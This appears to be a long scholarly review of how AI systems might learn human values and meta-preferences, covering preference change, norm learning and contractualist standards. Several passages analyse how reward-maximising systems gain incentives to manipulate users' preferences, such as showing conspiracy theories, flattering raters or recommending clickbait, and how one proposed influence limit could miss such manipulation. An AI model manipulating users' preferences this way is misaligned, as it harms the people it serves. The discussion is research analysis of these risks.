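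In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner compares a person following her meta-preferences to water flowing downhill. She may settle in a nearby lake, somewhat more consistent but still recognisably herself, which is a good end point. Or she may reach the ocean, a bad end point where many different people end up and little remains of where each began. Armstrong is similarly suspicious of processes that turn very different minds into similar ones. But Steiner notes that people can also change their preferences in sudden jumps, which makes closeness hard to measure. When a listener suggested that one jump might count as a short distance, he replied that distance was the problem.

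Staying close to the starting point does not protect against meta-preferences that are bad to begin with. One reader of Armstrong's work said he would worry less about applying the synthesis to a careful philosopher such as William MacAskill, but thought that many people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong answered that he would give more weight to those people's ordinary preferences, and agreed that meta-preferences can be both ignorant and confident. Weighing meta-preferences by their strength does not solve this, because people may hold ignorant ones strongly. Somebody still has to judge which ones are ignorant, and that requires a normative assumption.

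The reader also pointed out that if MacAskill wants to discover his values by doing philosophy, the system must learn how to do philosophy. Armstrong replied that the system could simulate MacAskill until he found a good method, or look for a description of one that he would accept. Armstrong expected his own procedure to give MacAskill only an adequate result. That is enough if the aim is to avoid disaster, but less satisfactory for someone who mainly wants to get the philosophy right.

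### A value that will be all or nothing

Extrapolation can also fail when it correctly predicts how a person will change. The man whose religious faith is equally likely to take over his life or disappear will end up giving it a weight of 1 or 0, so he will disagree with a system that gives it the expected weight of 1/2.

Suppose the system has to decide what to do with his savings. The figures, which are invented, show how well each plan would satisfy him in each future.

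| Plan | If his faith takes over | If his faith disappears | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give everything to his church | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Divide the money | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wait, then follow his wishes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the decision cannot wait, dividing the money is sensible, even though neither future self would choose it. The weight of 1/2 expresses the system's uncertainty and should not be read as describing a moderately religious man. If the decision can wait, waiting is better unless the delay lowers the value of the outcome by more than 0.4. Yudkowsky likewise wants a system to keep options open when people's future decisions are unpredictable.

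If the man wants the system's values to agree with his own, the best weight depends on how much he minds disagreements of different sizes. A weight of 1/2 will be wrong by 1/2 in either future, while a weight of 0 or 1 will be exactly right half the time and completely wrong the other half, so the average error is 1/2 in every case. A weight of 1/2 is best if he minds large disagreements most, but 0 or 1 is better if only exact agreement matters to him.

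In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong tries to limit manipulation, such as steering the man towards a moderate faith, by averaging only over futures in which people develop their values without undue interference from the system. He calls the definition of those futures vitally important but unfinished. Even a good definition would protect only the estimate of the man's values, and would not by itself stop the system from changing him if it had a reason to.

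That reason can become stronger if the system adopts whatever values he eventually has. Suppose it could satisfy him to 0.9 if he became religious but only to 0.6 if he did not. If both outcomes were equally likely, leaving him alone would yield 0.75 on average, while converting him would yield 0.9. A system that maximised his future satisfaction would try to convert him.

### Systems that change the preferences they serve

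AI systems already influence preferences in less dramatic ways. Franklin and colleagues explain that a recommendation can change what people do, and people often come to like what they do. Serving the preferences users would have under ideal conditions does not avoid the problem, because meta-preferences determine which conditions count as ideal. Franklin and colleagues therefore consider meta-preferences necessary to any framework for the ethics of preference change. A system that can influence what people want may also be able to influence which conditions they regard as ideal.

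Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has states s, actions a, a rule that gives the probability of each next state s′, and one reward function. They then add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action can affect both the world and the person, according to

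T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The same event can therefore receive different scores from the same person at different times. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Ordinary Bob scores being shown them at −100. If he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores zero, and the system judges each step by the preferences Bob has at the time. Showing him conspiracies for H steps then earns

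−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2).

This is positive from the third step onwards, so any system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people with two possible sets of preferences, when the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

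Judging everything by a person's initial preferences does not solve the problem either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will hate it and score each further step at −10. A system that followed only his initial preferences would keep him writing anyway. It would also change his preferences as a side effect, because becoming a poet makes him dislike poetry.

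Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Prevents legitimate changes of mind, or makes Derek miserable |
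| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, with no influence on how they develop | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has at that step, with no planning beyond it | Makes the system less capable and can still favour clickbait |
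| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Requires a justification for the choice, and can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could have | May allow only inaction |

Some of these resemble existing methods. Recommender systems that count clicks as they happen come close to real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward when people judge an answer after reading it, since the answer may have flattered or misled them by then. These comparisons depend on simplifications, so they do not show that every such system manipulates its users.

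Shortening the planning period can remove the incentive to convert Bob, but it strengthens the incentive to recommend clickbait. Clickbait brings more clicks at first but makes users trust later recommendations less. A system that plans only one step ahead will recommend it, while one that plans further ahead may account for the lost trust.

ParetoUD stands for a Pareto-efficient policy that is unambiguously desirable. The policy must be at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could have, and no other policy may be better under one set without being worse under another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies, because ordinary Bob objects to any conspiracy theories, even though the criterion sounds fair to both of his selves.

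Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward. Such an objective can undermine itself, as in Derek's case. If the designers decided that his ambition was what he really valued, the system would encourage him to become a poet, and he would stop valuing poetry.

Meta-preferences do not settle Bob's case either. Ordinary Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracies, even if he later becomes a believer, while the believer wants it always to show them, even if he later stops believing. The designers must still decide whose preference counts, and they can't do so from the mathematics alone. The numbers could be identical for piano lessons that a boy dislikes at first and later loves, but most people would approve of that influence.

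Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definition of optimal behaviour will work in every case. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help friends whose preferences change, without a theory of how to do it.

### Meta-preferences as limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI systems will influence people's preferences and try to set limits on how they do so. Their system estimates a person's well-being over time and tries to increase it, but may use only policies that satisfy five requirements, which they call meta-preferences.

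Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. For example, a job she takes to support her family should not leave her with no time for them. Reflective endorsement requires that she not be too dissatisfied with how things went overall when she looks back at the end. Bounded influence limits how far the system can move her preferences from a baseline, such as how they would have developed without it. For a student, the baseline might instead be how they would have developed with a human tutor. Epistemic integrity forbids the system from increasing the factual errors that shape her preferences, and empowerment requires it to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

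The requirements can compensate for one another's weaknesses. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he may endorse everything that happened to him, so reflective endorsement would not protect him. Epistemic integrity would protect him if the theories were false, but it would not protect someone whose tastes or moral opinions the system had changed without deceiving her. She would have to rely largely on bounded influence.

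The formula for bounded influence has a gap, however. For each time t, Kanwal and Tran compare the average preferences a policy would produce with the average under the baseline policy:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t] under the policy, E[θ_t] under the baseline),

where d measures distance. Both Δ(t) and its total over time must stay below set limits. Now take the man whose faith will have a weight of 0 or 1, and let that weight be θ. Without the system, the average is 1/2. If the system manipulates him into a moderate faith with a weight of exactly 1/2, the average is still 1/2, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes, as the constrained objective of Carroll and colleagues does, would detect the change.

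Another problem is that Kanwal and Tran introduce the limit on Δ(t) as a limit on the speed of change, but it restricts how far preferences have moved by a given time. With a limit of 0.1, the system could move someone's preferences by 0.1 in a single day but not by 0.01 a week for twenty weeks, although most people would probably find the slower change less alarming. A separate limit on the change from one step to the next would fix this.

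Calling these requirements meta-preferences can also mislead, because designers impose them whether or not the user shares them. A woman who enters a monastery hoping to become a different person may not want any limit on how much her preferences change. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their list reflects normative choices and that other lists are possible. They also note that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction.

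Kanwal and Tran call this work a sketch and do not test the proposal in it. They leave open how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction and distance, where to set the limits, and which baseline to use. Bounded influence would be particularly difficult to test because nobody can observe how the same person's preferences would have developed without the system. Researchers could randomly give some people access and compare the groups, but this would measure the average effect and might miss large changes in opposite directions.

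## Learning norms or stated values instead of one utility function

Kanwal and Tran's requirements restrict how an AI system may raise a person's well-being, but the system still has a single quantity to raise. Many of the difficulties with meta-preferences come from wanting such a quantity. Martin's wish to be free of prejudice and his wish to trust his instincts need exact weights only because somebody intends to add them up. Some researchers would therefore have AI systems learn something other than a single utility function, such as the reasons behind people's preferences or the rules that people could agree to live by.

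### What a ranking leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues against assumptions it calls preferentist: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents ought to, and that an AI system is aligned when it satisfies one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many.

One objection is that a preference carries little information, because it only ranks one option above another. If a woman prefers one film to another because it is funnier, the ranking doesn't include her reason, and a system given only the ranking can't work out which of two plays she would enjoy. Philosophers call concepts like "funny", "healthy" and "helpful" thick, because they describe and evaluate at the same time. Judging whether an act was helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act brought it closer, so a list of observable features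 would be a poor substitute.

Reasons matter for meta-preferences too. Suppose two recruiters rank the same applicants in the same order, one by how well the applicants explain their work and the other by how much they sound like native speakers. Someone who wishes to be free of prejudice would object to the second recruiter's reason but not to the order itself. A system that had learned only the order could not apply that wish.

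A second objection is that people cannot always trade one value for another at a fixed rate. A woman might have to choose between staying in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If she found them equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to move, but she may still have no preference. In that case she has a preferential gap, which no utility function can represent.

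A system could represent the gap by keeping separate scores for security and freedom and allowing a range of weights. Suppose moving scores 9 for security and 2 for freedom, staying scores 3 for security and 8 for freedom, and she would accept any weight on security from 40% to 60%.

| Weight on security | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 6.2 | 5.0 |

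Since the answer changes within the range of weights she accepts, the system should tell her that her values don't decide the question. It could still advise her against a third country that scored 2 for both, because it is worse at every weight.

### Whether gaps can last

Gaps seem to expose people to the same kind of loss as the stamp collector's cycle. Suppose the woman plans to stay and has a retraining grant of $1,000. Someone offers her the move in exchange for staying and the grant, and she accepts because she does not consider it worse. The same person then offers to let her stay, but without the grant. She does not consider that worse than moving, so she accepts again and has lost $1,000.

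*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* answers, following the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, that the woman can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up staying with the grant, she refuses to stay without it, and she can do this without deciding whether moving is better than staying. Many decision theorists accept that rational people can have gaps in their preferences, provided that the gaps could be filled in coherently. The woman's gap could be, but nothing added to the stamp collector's preferences would make them coherent.

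Armstrong's case for a utility function rests on his worry that inconsistent values drift, so it does not depend on rationality requiring one. The rule about rejected options answers part of this worry, because she can follow it for as long as she likes without being exploited. But it makes her later choices depend on the order of earlier offers. Once she has agreed to move, she will refuse to stay on slightly worse terms, though she would have accepted those terms if she had never received the first offer. Whoever arranges the offers can therefore influence where she lives.

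A utility function would prevent this, but only after somebody had filled the gap for her. A synthesis that gave security 51% of the weight would score moving at 5.57 and staying at 5.45. It would then consistently steer her abroad because of a difference she never expressed, and its stability would preserve that error just as it would preserve a correct answer. Where she can make the decision herself, leaving the gap open seems better. Armstrong's argument is stronger when a system has to act without consulting her, since it then needs a way to choose that isn't accidental.

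Gaps in an AI system's preferences may also make it safer. An assistant that adds up its rewards across all its tasks has a reason to persuade its user to set easy ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests a system that ranks the results of a given series of tasks but has no preference between different series. Such a system would try to do each task well and would gain nothing by manipulating the user's choice of task. It is unclear how to build one at scale.

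### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their role instead of maximising anyone's utility function. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. Reinforcement learning from human feedback already works partly this way. Developers often ask people comparing answers to judge whether they are helpful or harmless, so the comparisons are evidence about a standard and may have little to do with what those people would enjoy reading.

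For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. It admits when two options are hard to compare, puts her deeper values ahead of a passing request, and refuses to help her harm others.

Contractualism holds that a standard affecting many people should be one they could all agree to. Suppose most users would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favour such a model, but the copyright holders could reasonably object, and a fair agreement might give them a veto. Where people have not reached an agreement, designers could consider what those people would have agreed to if they had bargained. Alternatively, each group could have its own system, which does little harm as long as the system hardly affects anyone outside the group.

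Agreed rules go out of date, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests how a system might handle this. It treats a rule as the stored result of a bargain, which saves people the effort of bargaining again. When circumstances change, the system can go back to asking what the affected people would agree to. For example, a sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may no longer serve its purpose once the emergency is over. But a system that can set a rule aside can do so wrongly, just as a driver in a hurry might conclude too soon that the emergency is over.

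Role standards handle Martin's case well. A fair recruitment standard excludes accents from consideration whether or not he disowns his aversion to them, so a system that follows the standard doesn't have to measure his wish to be rid of that aversion. It would also treat applicants fairly if the recruiter were content with his prejudice, a case in which Armstrong's synthesis gives a bigoted result. But this works only because other people have a claim on how Martin does his job. No professional standard covers how Ruth should balance her family and her career. An assistant that respects her values still has to find out what they are, including what she thinks of her own ambition.

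Developers of AI assistants have to decide how much to rely on fixed rules. Anthropic publishes a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should behave. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the 2026 version's warning that rules, though predictable and easy to check, "fail to anticipate every situation". An assistant that uses judgement can adapt to new situations and weigh competing considerations, but it needs some test of whether it has judged well.

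An obvious candidate is what the user would endorse on reflection. This test would favour honest criticism for someone who asks for it but gives her highest ratings to praise. But it brings back the difficulties of extrapolation, so it is most useful where nearly any kind of reflection would give the same answer, as with flattery that she would be embarrassed to discover. It helps much less with whether she should take the promotion.

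### Feedback at every level

Any standard that designers write down may be mistaken, and so may their method for correcting it. One response is to build a system that treats no level of feedback as final. What a person should do depends on her goals, her beliefs, and how she should act when she is unsure of them. She can also be unsure how to act in that case, and how to resolve this further uncertainty. The system would try to learn at all these levels at once, whereas an ordinary value learner learns only a utility function.

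The system's designers would give it several rough accounts of what people value, such as what they say, what they choose and what they would conclude after thinking for a very long time. They would also explain what is wrong with each. People misreport their wishes, give in to temptation, and might go mad if they thought for long enough. The system would generalise from these explanations to flaws that nobody had mentioned.

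Ruth could then tell the system that 0.7 is too much weight for her family, that it should not have read her messages to get that figure, or that it takes her too seriously when she is tired. The last correction is about how the system should learn from the other two. A system that accepted only corrections to the weight would keep changing the figure but would still read her messages to get it.

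Adding more levels would not be enough, because the highest one would always go unexamined. The aim is a level that also oversees itself. The system would still need some fixed procedure for making revisions, but that procedure could allow a wide range of changes, just as a computer's fixed hardware can run a vast range of programs. A standard Bayesian learner can revise its beliefs about almost any fact, but not the rule it uses to learn from evidence. The proposed system would have a smaller fixed part and could learn which kinds of reasoning to trust.

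That removes the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't show that the process would converge. A regress of rules about uncertainty converges only under certain conditions, and feedback from people may not meet them. So far this approach is a research direction, with no algorithm that anyone could test on Ruth. It would also give a manipulative persuader a second target, since he could try to change what she counts as good evidence as well as her view of her career.

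### Judging which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to collect people's views about values directly. They define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, and that matter to the person for more than instrumental reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check whether it is open, which is only a practical concern, and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, which reflects a value.

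Five hundred Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation, took part online. Each picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider in its answer. If participants began with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. The interview produced a short description of a value in 97% of cases. The whole process took about 15 minutes.

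Klingefjord and colleagues had each participant read three GPT-4-written stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another, and judge whether the person had become wiser. They did not ask participants which values they preferred. A value counts as wiser in a given situation if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because it clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances that with something else. For example, participants thought it wiser to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of viewpoints. When a majority agreed that a change made the person wiser, it became a link in a graph, which ended up with 85 values and 100 links.

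These judgements are about which values people ought to have, so they are close to meta-preferences. But they concern other people's values, and they are more beliefs than wishes. They may also reflect the participant's own values, as judgements about the "true self" do.

The graph can give more influence to people with relevant experience. Klingefjord and colleagues ranked its values using Google's method for ranking web pages, in which each value passes part of its score to the values participants judged wiser. In the 60 conversations with participants who had had an abortion or considered one, the most common value was "informed autonomy", expressed in 22%. It rose to the top of the graph ranking as more participants' judgements came in, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This is encouraging, but it is only one value in one scenario.

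About 89% of participants also felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. This is good evidence that people would accept such a procedure, but weaker evidence that the values at the top are wiser. GPT-4 had instructions to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and an equally persuasive story for the reverse change might also have won a majority. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple test would be to show each change to some participants and its reverse to others.

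The graph contained only one small cycle, in which each value was judged wiser than the one before it and the first was judged wiser than the last. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the cycle's links when they ranked the values. An invented example shows why this was reasonable. Suppose participants agree that Q is wiser than P and R is wiser than Q, and that B is wiser than A, C is wiser than B, and A is wiser than C. In a standard version of Google's method, each value passes on 85% of its score and the remainder is shared equally among all the values. R then gets about 10% of the total, while A, B and C get about 26% each. The values in the cycle rank far above R because they keep passing their scores to one another, even though participants judged no value wiser than R.

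Cycles can arise even if every participant is consistent. If a third of them rank three values A, B, C from wisest to least wise, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds consider A wiser than B, two thirds B wiser than C, and two thirds C wiser than A. Such cycles had little chance to appear in the study, because the graph linked fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of its 85 values. Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles where a question is really about who has power over whom. They have no way to resolve these cycles, and suggest holding a vote or giving the opposing groups separate models.

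### Rules that seem to have no purpose

A system that learns a community's norms has to decide which of the community's habits matter. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, give the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke the feathers over a fire and use only dark ones. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine, since they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A system that learned arrow-making by inverse reinforcement learning might reasonably skip the smoking and use whatever feathers were available. But the Awá mock the one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

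Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, but stress that it may mean a great deal to the people who follow it. They argue that people learn from such rules whether their group still punishes violations. In their model, some members always punish violations they witness and others never do. A would-be violator obeys a rule only if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point if it is obeyed and loses 1 if it is broken. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses points, but still learns whether the bystander was a punisher. Members who lose confidence in the group can leave permanently.

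Suppose a member believes, because of rumours, that only 40% of the others are punishers, when 70% are. She expects to lose 0.2 points whenever she is the victim in an important case, so she is inclined to leave. If her belief has the weight of five observations (two punishers and three non-punishers) and she then watches ten silly cases with seven punishers, her estimate rises to 9/15, or 60%. She now expects to gain 0.2 points, so she stays. Without silly rules, she would have had to risk ten important cases to learn as much.

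When showing a willingness to punish took few points, having many silly rules helped simulated groups of 100 survive a false loss of confidence. It also made groups collapse faster when there really were too few punishers, which is better for members who would otherwise stay and lose points. But when punishers lost 0.02 points per interaction by showing that they would punish, groups with many silly rules soon fell apart. If 95% of interactions concern silly rules, that loss adds up to 0.4 points for every interaction that concerns an important rule. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

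The model assumes that punishers exist, so it does not address Axelrod's problem of why anyone bothers to punish. It also doesn't show that members endorse their silly rules. The man with the bright feathers may think his arrows are better, and some of those who mock him may privately agree. A system that reproduced every enforced custom would fit in with the village, but it might help enforce a rule that most villagers would be glad to drop.

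### How well current systems learn norms

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could learn invented norms, since they already know many existing ones from training. A small model joined two others discussing difficult exam questions. The other two followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble" or writing more than 400 words. If the newcomer broke the rule, the others replied only "No response." and it lost the benefit of their reasoning.

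Newcomers that could only look back over their last ten discussions largely failed to learn the rules, even when the newcomer was a much stronger model. Wynn and colleagues added a component designed to infer the rule and edit the newcomer's messages to fit it. This helped considerably, but performance varied with the kind of rule and the model the component used.

The models also had trouble telling rules from habits. In one experiment, the real rule required a certain symbol, but the messages also contained a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", which nobody enforced. One component inferred that every message must include all four. Models that followed the rule better also copied more of these habits, and they kept copying them even when penalized for it. Components that took refusals into account copied somewhat less. A newcomer who needs to avoid being excluded has good reason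 to copy everything, but the penalty should have removed that reason. A system with this weakness would mistake wearing winter coats in Pittsburgh for a norm, and might then criticize someone for not wearing one.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning several sets of values in a society instead of one. Each agent is asked which of two courses of action better serves a particular value, such as safety, and which it prefers overall. From the answers, the method learns one shared meaning for each value and groups the agents by how they weight the values.

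They tested it on simulated agents. In a firefighting task, each of the 15 agents had one of five sets of weights, and the method found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two. The weights of an agent's group reproduced about 97% of its preferences, compared with 92% for an existing method. In a driving task with 28 agents and 14 sets of weights, the method found between four and six groups and reproduced about 91% of preferences, compared with 89%.

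Keeping groups separate avoids averaging people who disagree. But within each group, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still assume that values trade off at fixed rates, so their model cannot represent the emigrant's gap. They also assume that people nearly agree about what each value means. The interviews by Klingefjord and colleagues suggest otherwise for some words, since "honesty" turned out to cover several values, including making careful claims about evidence and speaking from the heart at some risk to oneself. Finally, an agent's answers show how much weight it gives to safety, but not whether it would like to give safety more.

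### Which norms should hold

Even a system that could learn any norm would have to decide what to do when norms conflict. Martin's colleagues may expect him to do their friends a favour and also to treat all applicants alike. If the system gives each norm a weight, it has to choose the weights, and if it puts one norm first, it needs a reason that both sides could accept.

Some norms are also bad. A system that learned the norms Huckleberry Finn's neighbours enforced would have helped him return Jim to slavery, since that rule was clear and widely supported. Contractualism gives a better answer, because Jim could reasonably reject the rule. This protects Jim without having to decide whether Huck's sympathy or his conscience is more truly his own, but only if Jim counts among the people whose agreement matters. The slave owners' norms excluded him, so designers can't learn whose agreement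 to seek from a community's norms alone.

People also disagree about whether agreement is the right test for norms. A man may believe that his ancestors' customs bind him whether or not anyone alive would agree to them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would leave much of this to democratic institutions, where he could at least argue his case. That is probably the best available way to choose standards for systems that affect everyone, but it overrules him on the point he cares about most, much as Armstrong's procedure overrules a utilitarian who wants no compromise.

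An assistant can sometimes help people follow the norms they have while also helping them work toward the ones they would prefer. It can help Tomas, the fisherman, keep his village's rule about sharing and also campaign for an insurance fund. It would face a harder choice if the village had a norm against questioning its customs, because helping him obey that norm would mean refusing to help him change the sharing rule.
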